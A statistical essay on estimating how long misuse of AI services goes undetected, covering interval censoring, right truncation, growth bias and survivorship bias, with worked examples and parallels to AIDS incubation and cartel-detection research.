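| A | 2 to 10 | First confirmed violation; account creation, with no sign of earlier accounts |
| B | 5 to 40 | First confirmed violation; launch of the only product the actor could have used |
| C | 21 to 150 | First confirmed violation; account creation, with no sign of earlier accounts |
| D | 30 to unlimited | Misuse already under way in the oldest log; the actor may have had other accounts |
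| E | 60 to 400 | An AI-written article published 60 days before detection; account creation, with no sign of earlier accounts |

Even these rough limits put the median, the middle of the five lags, between 21 and 150 days. It can't be lower than 21 because three cases (C, D and E) have lags of at least 21 days, and it can't be higher than 150 because three cases (A, B and C) have lags of at most 150 days.

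The mean lag is at least 23.6 days, the average of the five cases' shortest possible lags, but it has no upper limit because case D has none. A and B were certainly detected within 50 days, C and D may have been, and E was not, so between 40% and 80% of the cases were. These limits hold for any true lags within the five intervals, but they describe only these five cases, and another five might look quite different.

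### Turnbull's estimator

In 1976 the statistician Bruce Turnbull described a way to estimate a whole distribution from intervals like these. The method finds the distribution that makes the observed intervals most probable, without assuming that lags follow a particular curve.

The first step is to find which lags can have any probability, or "weight". *Gone with the Record* (2022) proves that weight is needed only on stretches that start at one case's shortest possible lag and end at the same or another case's longest, with no other shortest or longest lag in between. For example, a lag of 200 days fits cases D and E, while a lag of 100 days fits C, D and E. Moving weight from 200 to 100 days makes case C more probable and no case less probable, so the best estimate has no weight at 200. For the five cases, this leaves only the stretches 5–10, 30–40 and 60–150 days.

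The second step is to write down how probable each case is. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) gives this as the share of lags up to the case's longest limit minus the share up to its shortest. If the three stretches have weights *a*, *b* and *c*, case A has probability *a*, case B has *a* + *b*, cases C and D each have *b* + *c*, and case E has *c*. The probability of all five intervals together is

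a × (a + b) × (b + c)² × c.

The third step finds the best weights by repeated updating, starting with a third on each stretch. Each case counts as one unit, divided among the stretches that fit it in proportion to their current weights. In the first round, case A's whole unit goes to 5–10 days and case E's goes to 60–150 days. Case B's unit splits evenly between the first two stretches, and the units for C and D each split evenly between the last two. The totals are 1.5, 1.5 and 2 units, and dividing them by five gives the new weights. The process repeats with these weights until they stop changing.

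| Round | 5–10 days | 30–40 days | 60–150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 27.1% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 25.0% | 44.5% |
| Final | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

Under the final weights, half of all lags are at most 40 days and half are at least 60, so any value from 40 to 60 days is a median. The estimated share detected within 50 days is exactly 50%, although the five intervals alone are consistent with anything from 40% to 80%. The extra precision comes from choosing the most probable distribution, and it is not very trustworthy with only five cases.

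The method also doesn't determine where the weight lies inside each stretch, as *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) points out. The half of the weight on 60–150 days could all be at 60 days or all at 150, so the share detected within 100 days could be anything from 50% to 100%. Drawing a smooth curve through the stretch means guessing how the weight is spread.

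Some misuse may also go undetected for more than 150 days, even though the estimate puts no weight there. Case D could have lasted for years and case E for 400 days. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) offers a more cautious version of the estimate. With *n* cases, it multiplies Turnbull's weights by *n*/(*n* + 1) and lets the remaining 1/(*n* + 1) fall anywhere. For the five cases, up to a sixth of the weight can then lie beyond 150 days, and the share detected within 50 days becomes a range of 42% to 58%.

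The updating can stop at the wrong answer if the starting weights are poorly chosen. *Maximum Approximate Bernstein Likelihood Estimation in Proportional Hazard Model for Interval-Censored Data* (2019) repeats a 1994 example by Gentleman and Geyer, with the intervals 0–1, 0–2, 0–2, 1–3, 1–3 and 2–3. The data are most probable with a third of the weight on each of 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3. But if 1–2 starts with no weight, it never receives any, and the updating settles on half the weight on 0–1 and half on 2–3. The data are 29% less probable under those weights than under the best ones.

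*Gone with the Record* includes a test that catches this error. For each stretch, the analyst takes every case that fits it, divides one by that case's probability, and adds up the results. No sum may exceed the total number of cases. With the wrong weights, the middle stretch fits four cases of probability one half, so its sum is 8, although there are only 6 cases. In the five-case example, all three sums are exactly 5. Some datasets have several equally good sets of weights, so a correct answer may not be the only one.

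A more serious problem for misuse data is the method's assumption that a case's limits show only that its lag lies between them. Skilled actors may stay hidden for longer and leave fewer traces, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. Their cases would then have the widest intervals and the longest lags, but the method spreads each case across the possible lags based on the lags of better-dated cases. In the final estimate, case D counts as a quarter of a case at 30–40 days and three quarters at 60–150 days, even if the actor had been active for two years.

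### When the detection date is vague too

The five cases assume an exact detection date, which the published reports rarely give.

When the dates of both events are uncertain, statisticians call this double interval censoring. In 1989, Victor De Gruttola and Stephen Lagakos extended Turnbull's approach to this problem so they could estimate how long people with haemophilia took to develop AIDS after catching HIV from contaminated blood products. Blood tests could only narrow each infection down to a period between two dates. Charniga and colleagues note that data on disease delays are almost always doubly censored, if only because doctors record the day of an event and not the hour.

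Subtracting the dates still gives a shortest and a longest lag, but it loses information. If an operation began in week 1, 2 or 3 and the provider detected it in week 4 or 5, the lag is between one and four weeks. Of the six possible combinations of start and detection weeks, two give a lag of two weeks, two give three weeks, one gives one week and one gives four.

The combinations aren't equally likely, either. How likely each is depends on how common its lag is and on how many operations began in its starting week. If *g*(*e*) is the rate at which operations begin at time *e*, and *F*(*t*) is the share of lags no longer than *t*, then the weight of a case that began between *E*₁ and *E*₂ and was detected between *D*₁ and *D*₂ is proportional to

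∫ g(e) [F(D₂ − e) − F(D₁ − e)] de,

with *e* running from *E*₁ to *E*₂. The formula goes through every possible start and asks how often a lag from that start would end in the detection window.

Suppose one-week lags are twice as common as two-week lags, which are twice as common as three-week lags, and so on. If equal numbers of operations began each week, the expected lag in this case is 1.9 weeks. If the number of new operations doubled every week, later starts are more likely and the expected lag falls to 1.6 weeks. Both calculations use the same dates, so an analyst needs some idea of how quickly misuse is growing before estimating the lag.

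### Why midpoints mislead

A common shortcut is to treat each event as if it happened in the middle of its interval. In the example with weeks, this gives a lag of 2.5 weeks, which is too long under either assumption about growth.

The errors can be much larger when the interval starts with account creation. Suppose a provider catches a conspicuous operation from the worked example on an account that is 60 days old. If the misuse was equally likely to begin on any of those days, the expected lag is about 10 days, because most conspicuous operations are caught quickly. The midpoint estimate is 30 days. If someone stole a key from a three-year-old account and misused it for three weeks before being caught, the midpoint would be about a year and a half. But if an actor opened an account and began misusing it that day, the midpoint would be half the true lag.

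An interval with no upper limit also has no midpoint. In the five-case example, the midpoints of A, B, C and E are 6, 22.5, 85.5 and 230 days, and D has none. Dropping D gives a median of 54 days, while using its minimum of 30 days gives a median of 30. Any margin of error calculated for either median will be too narrow because the calculation treats guesses as measurements.

Charniga and colleagues recommend that analysts always adjust for interval censoring. Their preferred method estimates the two unknown event times together with the distribution of delays. The starting assumption is that an event was equally likely at any point in its interval, which works well when the interval is a day. They warn that this assumption becomes unreliable when intervals are long, and for AI misuse the interval for onset can be months or years.

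## Misuse not yet detected when the data are collected

Even if every caught case had exact onset and detection dates, the average lag would still be too short, because the cases that take longest to detect are not on the list yet. The lag in the drone-swarm case is at most 108 days only because Anthropic's report stops at the end of August 2026. If Anthropic had found that operation in October instead, the case would be missing from the report, not listed with a longer lag.

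Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, point out that right truncation arises whenever researchers find cases through the second of two events and then date the first. Misuse investigators do this when they detect misuse and then work out when it began.

If the list also included undetected operations, analysts could use the Kaplan-Meier method, the standard tool for right-censored data. For each lag, the method divides the number of operations detected at that lag by the number still undetected just before it. An operation that has gone undetected for 50 days counts in the denominator for every lag up to 50 days. A list of caught cases contains no such operations, so the denominators are too small and the method just reproduces the distribution of the listed lags.

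Medical papers sometimes confuse censoring with truncation. Lui, Peterman and colleagues (1988) write that "right censoring" affects their data on 37 children who developed AIDS after blood transfusions. But the data are truncated, because they exclude infected children who had not yet developed AIDS. The paper's method, a truncated distribution, does fit the problem.

### The average lag on a 90-day list

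Suppose ten operations begin every day for 90 days, and the provider will eventually catch all 900. (Operations it never catches are a separate problem.) The lags from start to detection follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the detection hazard is a constant 1/60 per day. The list closes at the end of day 90. This population is separate from the worked example.

An operation that begins *u* days before the list closes has a chance of 1 − e^(−u/60) of being on it. Averaging over all the possible values of *u* gives the share that the provider has caught by then:

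(1/90) ∫₀⁹⁰ (1 − e^(−u/60)) du = 1 − (60/90)(1 − e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.48.

The list therefore has about 434 cases, and the other 466 operations are still running unseen. An operation with a lag of *t* days can be on the list only if it began at least *t* days before the end, so the list includes a fraction (90 − t)/90 of such operations. The mean lag on the list is

∫₀⁹⁰ t (90 − t) e^(−t/60) dt / ∫₀⁹⁰ (90 − t) e^(−t/60) dt ≈ 23 days.

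The average lag of the listed operations is well under half the true mean of 60 days. The operations missing from the list will have an average lag of 94 days. Of all 900 operations, 37% take more than 60 days to detect, but only 5% of the listed ones do.

Truncation has caused errors with practical consequences in medicine. Charniga and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 in early 2020 in which correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. A health agency that wanted quarantine to cover 99% of cases would have set it at 10 days using the uncorrected estimate and 14 days using the corrected one.

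Truncation can also make a provider's monitoring seem to improve when nothing has changed. The more recently an operation began, the faster the provider must have caught it for the case to be on the list.

| Day the operation began | Share caught by day 90 | Mean lag of those caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 34 days |
| 45 | 53% | 20 days |
| 80 | 15% | 5 days |

If a provider sorted its cases by start date, the average lag would fall from 34 days to 5 over less than three months of start dates, even though the detection hazard stayed the same.

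A list that covers a longer period helps, as the next table shows for the same 60-day mean. In each row, operations begin at a constant rate from the list's first day to its last.

| Period covered | Share caught by the end | Mean lag on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 9 days |
| 90 days | 48% | 23 days |
| 1 year | 84% | 48 days |
| 3 years | 95% | 57 days |

How long a period the list must cover depends on the lags themselves, which the analyst is trying to measure. If the true mean were 600 days instead of 60, the average on the 90-day list would rise only from 23 days to 29. With a constant hazard, that average can never exceed 30 days, a third of the period, however bad the monitoring is. The worse monitoring would also reduce the number of cases on the list from 434 to 64, but an outsider who doesn't know that 900 operations began can't tell whether 64 is a small share of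 them or nearly all.

Differences in lag between kinds of operation also shrink. The documentation for coxrt, a software package for right-truncated data, includes a simulation in which two groups with clearly different lags become almost identical as the observation period gets shorter. In the worked example, caught operations have a mean lag of 10 days if conspicuous and 100 days if quiet. On a list covering only the first 30 days of misuse, the averages would be 6 and 10 days.

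### Correcting for the cutoff

The usual way to fit a distribution is to choose the one under which the observed lags are most probable. Without any correction, each case contributes its density *f*(*t*), which measures how probable a lag of *t* days is. But a case that began on day *s* could be on a list that closed on day *c* only if its lag was at most *c* − *s*. The corrected likelihood takes this into account by dividing each density by the chance of detection before the cutoff:

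L = ∏ f(tᵢ) / F(c − sᵢ),

where *F*(*t*) is the share of lags no longer than *t*, and the product covers every case *i* on the list. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review this method and several alternatives. Drug-safety researchers need the same correction, because they know of an adverse reaction only after it has happened and someone has reported it. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* sets the corrected likelihood beside the naive one.

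Suppose an operation began on day 80 of the 90-day population and the provider caught it on day 85. It could be in the data only if it was caught within ten days, and the chance of that is 39% if the mean lag is 20 days and 15% if it is 60. Without the correction, a five-day lag is 2.5 times as probable under the shorter mean as under the longer one. After division by the chances of detection within ten days, it is about equally probable under both, so the case is hardly evidence for either.

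If the operation had begun on day 0 and the provider had caught it on day 5, the case would still support the 20-day mean by about two to one. The quick detection is informative because the case would have been listed even with a lag of 80 days.

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is much less precise than one from a complete dataset. With a complete dataset of 100 lags from the exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, the standard error of the estimated mean would be 6 days. With 100 cases from the 90-day list, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 21 days, which is about what eight cases from a complete dataset would give.

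With few cases, the mean lag may have no finite estimate. If the listed lags average at least half of the time available to them, the corrected likelihood for an exponential distribution keeps rising as the mean goes to infinity. In the 90-day population, the listed cases had 57 days available on average, half of which is about 28, and their average lag is 23 days. In a small sample, the average lag could easily reach half the available time by chance. The analyst could then give a lower limit for the mean but not an upper one.

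An analyst who knows how many operations began each week can improve on the corrected likelihood, as Seaman and colleagues show with a small example. Adapted to misuse, the example is a list of 20 operations caught over two weeks. All 20 began in the first week, and the provider caught ten that week and ten the next. The corrected likelihood uses only these 20 cases and estimates that half of all lags are under a week. But if as many operations began in the second week as in the first, the provider has so far missed all the later ones, which suggests that fewer than half of lags are that short. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption about how many operations began each week, and outsiders have little basis for making one.

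The correction also assumes that early and late operations have the same distribution of lags. If the provider installed a better classifier on day 60, the lags of recent operations would be short both because of truncation and because detection was faster. The coxrt documentation recommends testing whether lags depend on start dates after allowing for truncation.

### Working backwards from the longest lag

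The corrected likelihood can also give an estimate without assuming that lags follow a particular curve, such as an exponential. In the next invented population, 100 operations begin each week and the list closes after week 4.

| Week of onset | Caught the same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | Not caught yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | | 50 |
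| 3 | 20 | 20 | | | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | | | | 80 |

An outsider sees only the 170 caught cases, not the last column. The reverse-time estimator starts with the longest lag on the list, three weeks. Only operations from week 1 had time to reach a lag that long. The provider caught 60 of them, 10 after three weeks and the other 50, or five sixths, after two weeks or less.

The next step covers lags of two weeks, which only operations from weeks 1 and 2 had time to reach before the data were collected. Of these operations, 100 were caught with lags of at most two weeks, 20 of them after exactly two. The other four fifths were caught sooner, so the share with lags of at most one week is 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3. Operations from weeks 1 to 3 had time to reach a lag of one week. Of these, 120 were caught with lags of at most one week, half of them after exactly one, so the share caught in the same week is 2/3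 × 1/2 = 1/3.

In general, let *D*ⱼ be the number of cases with a lag of exactly *j*. Let *M*ⱼ be the number with a lag of at most *j*, counting only operations that began early enough for a lag of *j* to be on the list. If *m* is the longest lag that could be on the list, the estimate is

F(t) / F(m) = ∏ (1 − Dⱼ / Mⱼ), with *j* running from *t* + 1 to *m*.

| Lag | Share of the list | Reverse-time estimate | Share of all operations |
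|---|---|---|---|
| Same week | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 week | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 weeks | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| 3 weeks | 6% | 17% | 10% |
| Longer | None | Unknown | 40% |

The estimator exactly recovers the proportions among lags of up to three weeks, such as same-week detection being twice as common as detection after two weeks. But it gives no information about how many operations go undetected for longer than three weeks. The list would contain the same 170 cases if only 60 operations had begun each week and the provider had caught them all within three weeks, so the list can't be used to tell that provider from one that misses 40% of operations for longer.

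Estimates for the longest lags also rest on the least data, and every other estimate is multiplied by them. Among 304 people in England who had died with COVID-19 by April 5, 2020, Seaman and colleagues found only two whose symptoms began early enough for a 64-day delay to be visible. They therefore applied the reverse-time estimator only to delays of up to 31 days, which could have been observed in at least 20 people.

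Estimating the whole distribution requires assuming a curve and extending it past the data. For the same 304 people, the average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days, and 2% had taken more than 30 days. Seaman and colleagues fitted two common curves, each in four ways, and their corrected estimates of the share of deaths that take more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. The two curves looked much more alike when they compared them only over the first 31 days, so a curve's good fit to the observed lags is weak evidence for its shape beyond them.

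### AIDS after blood transfusions

Statisticians developed much of this theory in the 1980s to find out how long people with HIV took to develop AIDS. Most patients couldn't say when they had caught the virus, but those who got it from a blood transfusion often could. DTDA's *AIDS Blood Transfusion Data, doubly truncated* describes 295 patients diagnosed before July 1, 1986, whose infection investigators could attribute to a single transfusion or a short series. Their infection dates were therefore much easier to determine than the start dates of AI misuse.

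The main difficulty was the patients missing from the data. *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola, 1988) explains that nobody knew how many people had caught HIV from transfusions. Researchers knew only about those who had already developed AIDS. A patient infected in 1984 could be in the data only if AIDS developed within about two years.

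An early correction by Kung-Jong Lui and colleagues in 1986 assumed a particular curve and gave a mean incubation period of 4.5 years. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, noted that this estimate had wide confidence limits and that a rougher study had estimated 15 years. They separated patients by age at infection and found a mean of 1.97 years for children under five, 8.23 years for people aged 5 to 59, and 5.50 years for those aged 60 and over.

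Lagakos and colleagues avoided assuming a curve by analysing the process in reverse time. *Semiparametric tail-index estimation for randomly right-truncated heavy-tailed data* (2021) describes their data as covering 258 adults who were infected from April 1978 onwards and had developed AIDS by the end of June 1986. The data could therefore include incubation periods of at most a little over eight years. Their method could estimate how incubation periods of up to eight years were distributed, but not what share of patients would take longer to develop AIDS.

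Kalbfleisch and Lawless describe the same limit in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment* (1989). They modelled HIV infections and incubation periods together, and found that the data were not enough to estimate the total number of people infected or the percentiles of the incubation period, including its median. The same recorded cases could mean that many people were infected and most were still healthy because the typical incubation period was long, or that few were infected and most had already become ill because it was short.

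More data from Europe didn't settle the incubation time. *Incubation time for AIDS from French transfusion-associated cases* (Costagliola, Mary and colleagues, 1989) estimates a mean of 5.3 years, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.4 to 8.9. *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) gives medians for adults from 6.5 to 11 years, depending on the assumed curve and on whether the data ended in 1987 or 1988. Part of the difference between the 1987 and 1988 estimates may be real, since more patients were getting treatment that delayed AIDS by 1988. Misuse data have the same complication when a provider changes its monitoring.

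Researchers had good information on when HIV had spread through San Francisco's gay community, so they could estimate which incubation periods would explain the AIDS diagnoses recorded there. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) reports a median of 9.8 years, with less uncertainty than earlier estimates. If transfusion patients were similar, more than half of their incubation periods were too long to be in the data that Lagakos and colleagues had. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in age and health, but no reanalysis of the 258 cases could have revealed those longer periods.

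For AI misuse, the equivalent of the San Francisco data would be an independent count of how many operations begin each month, which outsiders don't have.

### Cases grouped by the date of disruption

The calculations so far follow operations forward from their start dates. Provider reports usually select cases by when the provider disrupted them, whenever they began. For simplicity, suppose that the provider disrupts each operation on the day it detects it. An operation disrupted on day *D* after a lag of *t* days began on day *D* − *t*. If *g*(*s*) is the rate at which operations begin on day *s*, the number of cases with that lag is proportional to

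g(D − t) f(t).

When operations begin at a steady rate, *g* is constant and the lags of the cases disrupted on any given day follow the true distribution *f*. The 90-day list had too few long lags because it included no operations from before day 0. A report on disruptions in August includes slow operations that began the previous year, which make up for the recent slow ones the provider hasn't caught yet.

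No lag can be longer than the service has existed. If the true mean lag is 60 days and operations have been starting since the service launched, cases disrupted 90 days after launch have a mean lag of 34 days. A year after launch the mean is 59 days, so the limit has little effect. But if the true mean is 600 days, cases disrupted a year after launch have a mean lag of only 164 days. The data on AIDS from transfusions had a similar early limit. HIV was still unknown before 1982, and *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) explains that doctors would have misclassified any earlier cases.

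Short log retention has the same effect if the analyst drops every case that began before the oldest log. If the true mean lag were 60 days and logs were kept for 30 days, this would remove 61% of cases, and the rest would have a mean lag of 14 days.

### When misuse is growing

Grouping cases by disruption date gives the wrong distribution of lags if more operations begin each month than the month before. Suppose the number of new operations doubles every 90 days. A case disrupted today with a lag of 90 days began when half as many operations were starting as now, and one with a lag of 180 days began when a quarter as many were. Short lags are therefore overrepresented among today's cases, even though the provider detects every operation with the same hazard.

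In symbols, *g*(*s*) is proportional to e^(λs), with a growth rate of λ = ln 2 / 90 ≈ 0.0077 a day. Substituting this into *g*(*D* − *t*) *f*(*t*) and dropping the factors that don't depend on *t* leaves

e^(−λt) × e^(−t/60) = e^(−(1/60 + λ)t).

This is again an exponential distribution, but the growth rate has been added to the detection hazard. Its mean is

1 / (1/60 + 0.0077) ≈ 41 days.

| New operations | Mean lag of disrupted cases (true mean 60 days) |
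|---|---|
| Double every 30 days | 25 days |
| Double every 90 days | 41 days |
| Double every 180 days | 49 days |
| Stay steady | 60 days |
| Halve every 90 days | 112 days |

Growth in misuse distorts long lags the most. If misuse doubled every 90 days, the mean lag of caught operations in the worked example would fall from 10 days to 9 for conspicuous operations, but from 100 days to 56 for quiet ones. Shrinking misuse raises the mean, because many of the cases the provider disrupts today began in a busier period.

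We can't tell from the lags alone whether detection is quick and misuse is steady, or detection is slow and misuse is growing fast. Seaman and colleagues show that data grouped this way determine only the sum of the detection rate and the growth rate. An observed average lag of 41 days is consistent with a true mean of 41 days if misuse is steady, 49 if it doubles every 180 days, and 78 if it doubles every 60. In their COVID-19 data, assuming a growth rate of 14% a day gave a mean delay of 36 days, while the methods that didn't fix the growth rate gave 19. The growth rate estimated from the data was 11%, so a modest error in the assumed rate may explain much of the difference.

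If the number of new operations grows exponentially at a steady rate, the number of cases a provider catches grows at the same rate, so the provider could estimate growth from its own counts. But the counts would also rise if the provider hired more investigators or improved its classifiers. Counts from published reports are even less reliable, because the provider decides how many cases to describe.

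Charniga and colleagues warn against correcting the same estimate for both truncation and growth. An analyst who follows operations forward from their start dates should correct for truncation, and one who works backwards from detection dates should correct for growth. Applying both corrections compensates twice for the same missing long lags and makes the estimate too high. Charniga and colleagues recommend working forward where possible.

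A report that covers several months of disruptions can be analysed in this forward direction even though the provider selected its cases by disruption date. If the report covers days *a* to *b*, a case that began on day *s* could be in it only if the provider caught it between those days. For an operation that began before day *a*, each density is therefore divided by

F(b − s) − F(a − s)

instead of *F*(*c* − *s*). For operations that began later, the second term is zero. An operation that began on December 1, 2024, could be in a report on disruptions from December 1, 2025, to August 31, 2026, only if its lag was between 365 and 638 days. The growth rate drops out of this calculation because it takes each start date as given. But it needs an onset date for every case, and only five of the fifteen published cases have even a date of first known use.

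## Misuse that ends without ever being caught

Correcting for truncation accounts for cases that are slow to be detected only if the provider would have caught them eventually. Some actors stop before they are caught. A scammer who gives up in March without ever being noticed will be missing from the provider's list of cases, however long the provider keeps collecting them.

Survivorship bias means judging a whole group by the members that passed through some filter. For example, estimating the returns of investment funds from the funds that still exist leaves out those that failed. For misuse, the filter is detection. The provider has a case only if it detects an operation before the operation ends.

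Economists have the same problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and they have disagreed about the direction of the bias. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, suggested that caught cartels typically last no longer than uncaught ones. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, suspected that caught cartels last longer, because authorities may never notice one that falls apart within months. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...*, showed that either can be right, and that there is no bias if every cartel faces the same risks.

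### A race between identical operations

Suppose that all operations have the same detection hazard *d* and the same unnoticed-ending hazard *q*. Both are constant, and they are independent, so an actor who is about to quit is no more likely to be caught than any other. The share of operations still running after *t* days is e^(−(d+q)t). The provider detects these at the rate *d*, so detections after exactly *t* days occur at the rate

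d e^(−(d+q)t).

Adding this up over all values of *t* gives the share of operations that the provider ever catches, which is *d*/(*d* + *q*). Dividing the rate by that share gives the distribution of durations among caught cases:

(d + q) e^(−(d+q)t).

The derivation for operations that end unnoticed is the same, except that the leading factor is *q* instead of *d*, and it also cancels. Caught operations, uncaught operations and all operations together therefore have the same distribution of durations, with a mean of 1/(*d* + *q*).

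The conspicuous operations in the worked example show why. Whichever day one of them ends, there is a 90% chance that detection ended it. The caught cases are therefore a random sample of all the endings, and caught and uncaught operations both last 10 days on average. If only quitting could end these operations, they would last 100 days on average. The uncaught ones are much shorter than that because the provider catches most of the actors who would have stayed longer.

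This works even if the hazards change over time, as long as the ratio between them stays constant. If the ratio changes as an operation gets older, the durations of caught operations are biased even when all operations are identical. Suppose actors quit at a rate of 0.05 a day, and the monitoring can't recognise an operation until it has ten days of activity, after which the detection hazard is also 0.05 a day. About 39% of operations stop within the first ten days, and the provider can't catch any of them. Caught operations last 20 days on average, compared with 14 days for all operations.

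In this formula, the durations depend on *d* and *q* only through their sum, so they can't be used to estimate the share of operations that are caught. A provider with a detection hazard of 0.09 per day and an unnoticed-ending hazard of 0.01 per day catches 90% of operations. A provider with these two numbers swapped catches 10%, but the average lag is 10 days at both. If 800 operations a year begin at the first provider and 7,200 at the second, each catches 720, and the two lists of lags look the same.

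### The yearly chance of catching a cartel

Cartel researchers faced this limit but did not always notice it. Bryant and Eckard studied 184 price-fixing cases that the US Department of Justice won between 1961 and 1988, and estimated that a cartel's chance of being indicted in a given year was at most 13% to 17%.

*Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities* (Merino Troncoso, 2020) treats the start and end of cartels as random events at steady rates, and assumes that every cartel ends in detection. The best estimate of the yearly detection rate is then one divided by the average cartel duration in years. An average of 7.7 years gives 13%, and 5.9 years gives 17%.

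But cartels also collapse on their own, for example when a member secretly undercuts the agreed price. Harrington and Wei point out that the 13% to 17% is therefore the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason. The yearly chance of detection can be that high only if cartels never collapse on their own.

Bryant and Eckard called their figure a maximum, but later writers often used it as the chance of getting caught. Harrington and Wei list several, including a study of the best level for European fines and an earlier paper by Harrington. One law article turned the yearly rate into a claim that only about 13% to 17% of US cartels are ever detected. A brief to a US appeals court cited the same research for the claim that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Neither claim follows, because if 15% of cartels end each year, the share that escapes detection could be anything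 from almost none to almost all.

An outside estimate of either hazard would give the other. Harrington and Wei mention a study of Finnish cartels from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal there. It put the yearly chance of a cartel ending at 4%. Illegal American cartels probably collapse more often, since firms can't enforce an illegal agreement in court. If they collapsed at the Finnish rate, most of their endings would be detections. No AI provider has published the equivalent figure for misuse, which is how often actors quit when nobody is about to catch them.

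### When operations differ

The proof applies to operations that all face the same hazards. Once the hazards differ, the caught cases are no longer a random sample, because some kinds of operation are more likely to be in it than others. If *p* is the share of a given kind that the provider catches and *m* is its mean duration, then

mean of caught cases − mean of all operations = Cov(p, m) / p̄,

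where *p̄* is the share caught across all kinds. The covariance, Cov(*p*, *m*), is positive when the longer-lasting kinds are also the ones the provider catches more often, and negative when it catches them less often.

Harrington and Wei show that the direction depends on which hazard varies. The next table has two invented populations, separate from the worked example. In each, half the operations last an average of 5 days and the other half an average of 40.

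| What varies | Hazards of the short kind (detection, unnoticed ending) | Hazards of the long kind | Share caught (short, long) | Mean of all | Mean of caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unnoticed endings | 0.02, 0.18 | 0.02, 0.005 | 10%, 80% | 22.5 days | 36 days |
| Only detection | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.005, 0.02 | 90%, 20% | 22.5 days | 11 days |

In the upper row, short operations end because their actors soon lose interest, usually before the provider notices them. The caught cases are therefore mostly persistent actors, as Levenstein and Suslow suspected for cartels, and their average length is too high. In the lower row, short operations end because the provider spots them quickly, so they make up most of the caught cases and the average is too low.

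The worked example is close to the lower row. The hazard of ending unnoticed is nearly the same for conspicuous and quiet operations, at 0.01 and 0.008 a day, but the detection hazard is 45 times as high for conspicuous operations as for quiet ones.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin each year | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| End unnoticed | 80 | 160 | 240 |
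| Running at any moment | 22 | 55 | 77 |

Quiet operations make up 5% of the caught cases but 71% of the operations running at any moment, because the provider misses four out of five of them and each lasts ten times as long as a conspicuous one. The 240 operations that the provider never catches last 70 days on average and account for 60% of all days of misuse.

The three questions about how long misuse goes undetected now have three different answers.

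| Quantity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of caught cases | 14.7 days | 7.4 days |
| Duration of all operations | 28 days | 9.2 days |
| Time to catch operations that never stopped | 109 days | 10.7 days |

An outsider who knew the exact lag of every caught case would calculate a mean of about two weeks. That is half the true average duration and less than a seventh of the time the provider would need to catch actors who never quit. The medians are much closer together because most operations are conspicuous, and the typical one ends within days by all three measures. Medians therefore provide almost no information about the quiet operations, which account for most of the misuse.

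### Where the 109 days come from

The longest of the three averages is also the least certain. If the provider could record every operation, caught or not, it would see an average of 28 days of misuse per operation. The other 81 days are an estimate of how much longer the 240 unnoticed operations would have gone on before the provider caught them. This estimate assumes, as before, that actors who quit are as easy to catch as those who stay.

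If each of those actors had quit one day before the provider would have caught them, the average would be 28 days instead of 109. If each could have continued for another year, the average would be 116 days.

More data of the same kind would not help. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The Identifiability of the Competing Risks Model*, discuss a theorem by the statisticians David Cox and Anastasios Tsiatis about events that compete to happen first. No matter how the times of the competing events are related, some set of independent times would produce exactly the same records of what happened first and when. A complete log of when and why each operation ended would therefore be consistent with quitting and detection being independent, even if nervous actors were quitting just ahead of detection.

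### Why the bias looked small for cartels

Harrington and Wei built a model to find out how large the bias is in practice. They assume that new cartels form at a constant rate and that the recorded start and end dates are correct. Each year, a cartel may collapse, be discovered while active, or be discovered just after collapsing. The probabilities of these events differ from cartel to cartel but don't change over time.

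They first tried 81 combinations of averages and spreads for the chances of collapse and discovery. In most of them, the average duration of caught cartels was within 20% of the average for all cartels. The largest error was an overestimate of 34%, which occurred when collapse was common and varied widely while discovery was rare and varied little.

Harrington and Wei then fitted the model to 224 convicted US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 years. Durations alone can't separate collapse from discovery, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values for the averages and spreads and gives more weight to those that make the observed durations more probable. They concluded that the average for caught cartels could be as much as 15% below or 10% above the true average. That would put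 the true average between about 5.3 and 6.8 years, and a cartel's chance of ending in a given year at about 17%. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Harrington called the small size of the bias the biggest surprise of the research.

One reason for the result is that variation in collapse rates and variation in discovery rates push the average in opposite directions and partly cancel. Another is that the durations showed little sign of a mixture of fragile and durable cartels. If every cartel had the same yearly chance of ending, an average duration of 5.8 years would imply a standard deviation of about 5.3 years. A mixture would make the standard deviation larger than that, but the actual figure was smaller.

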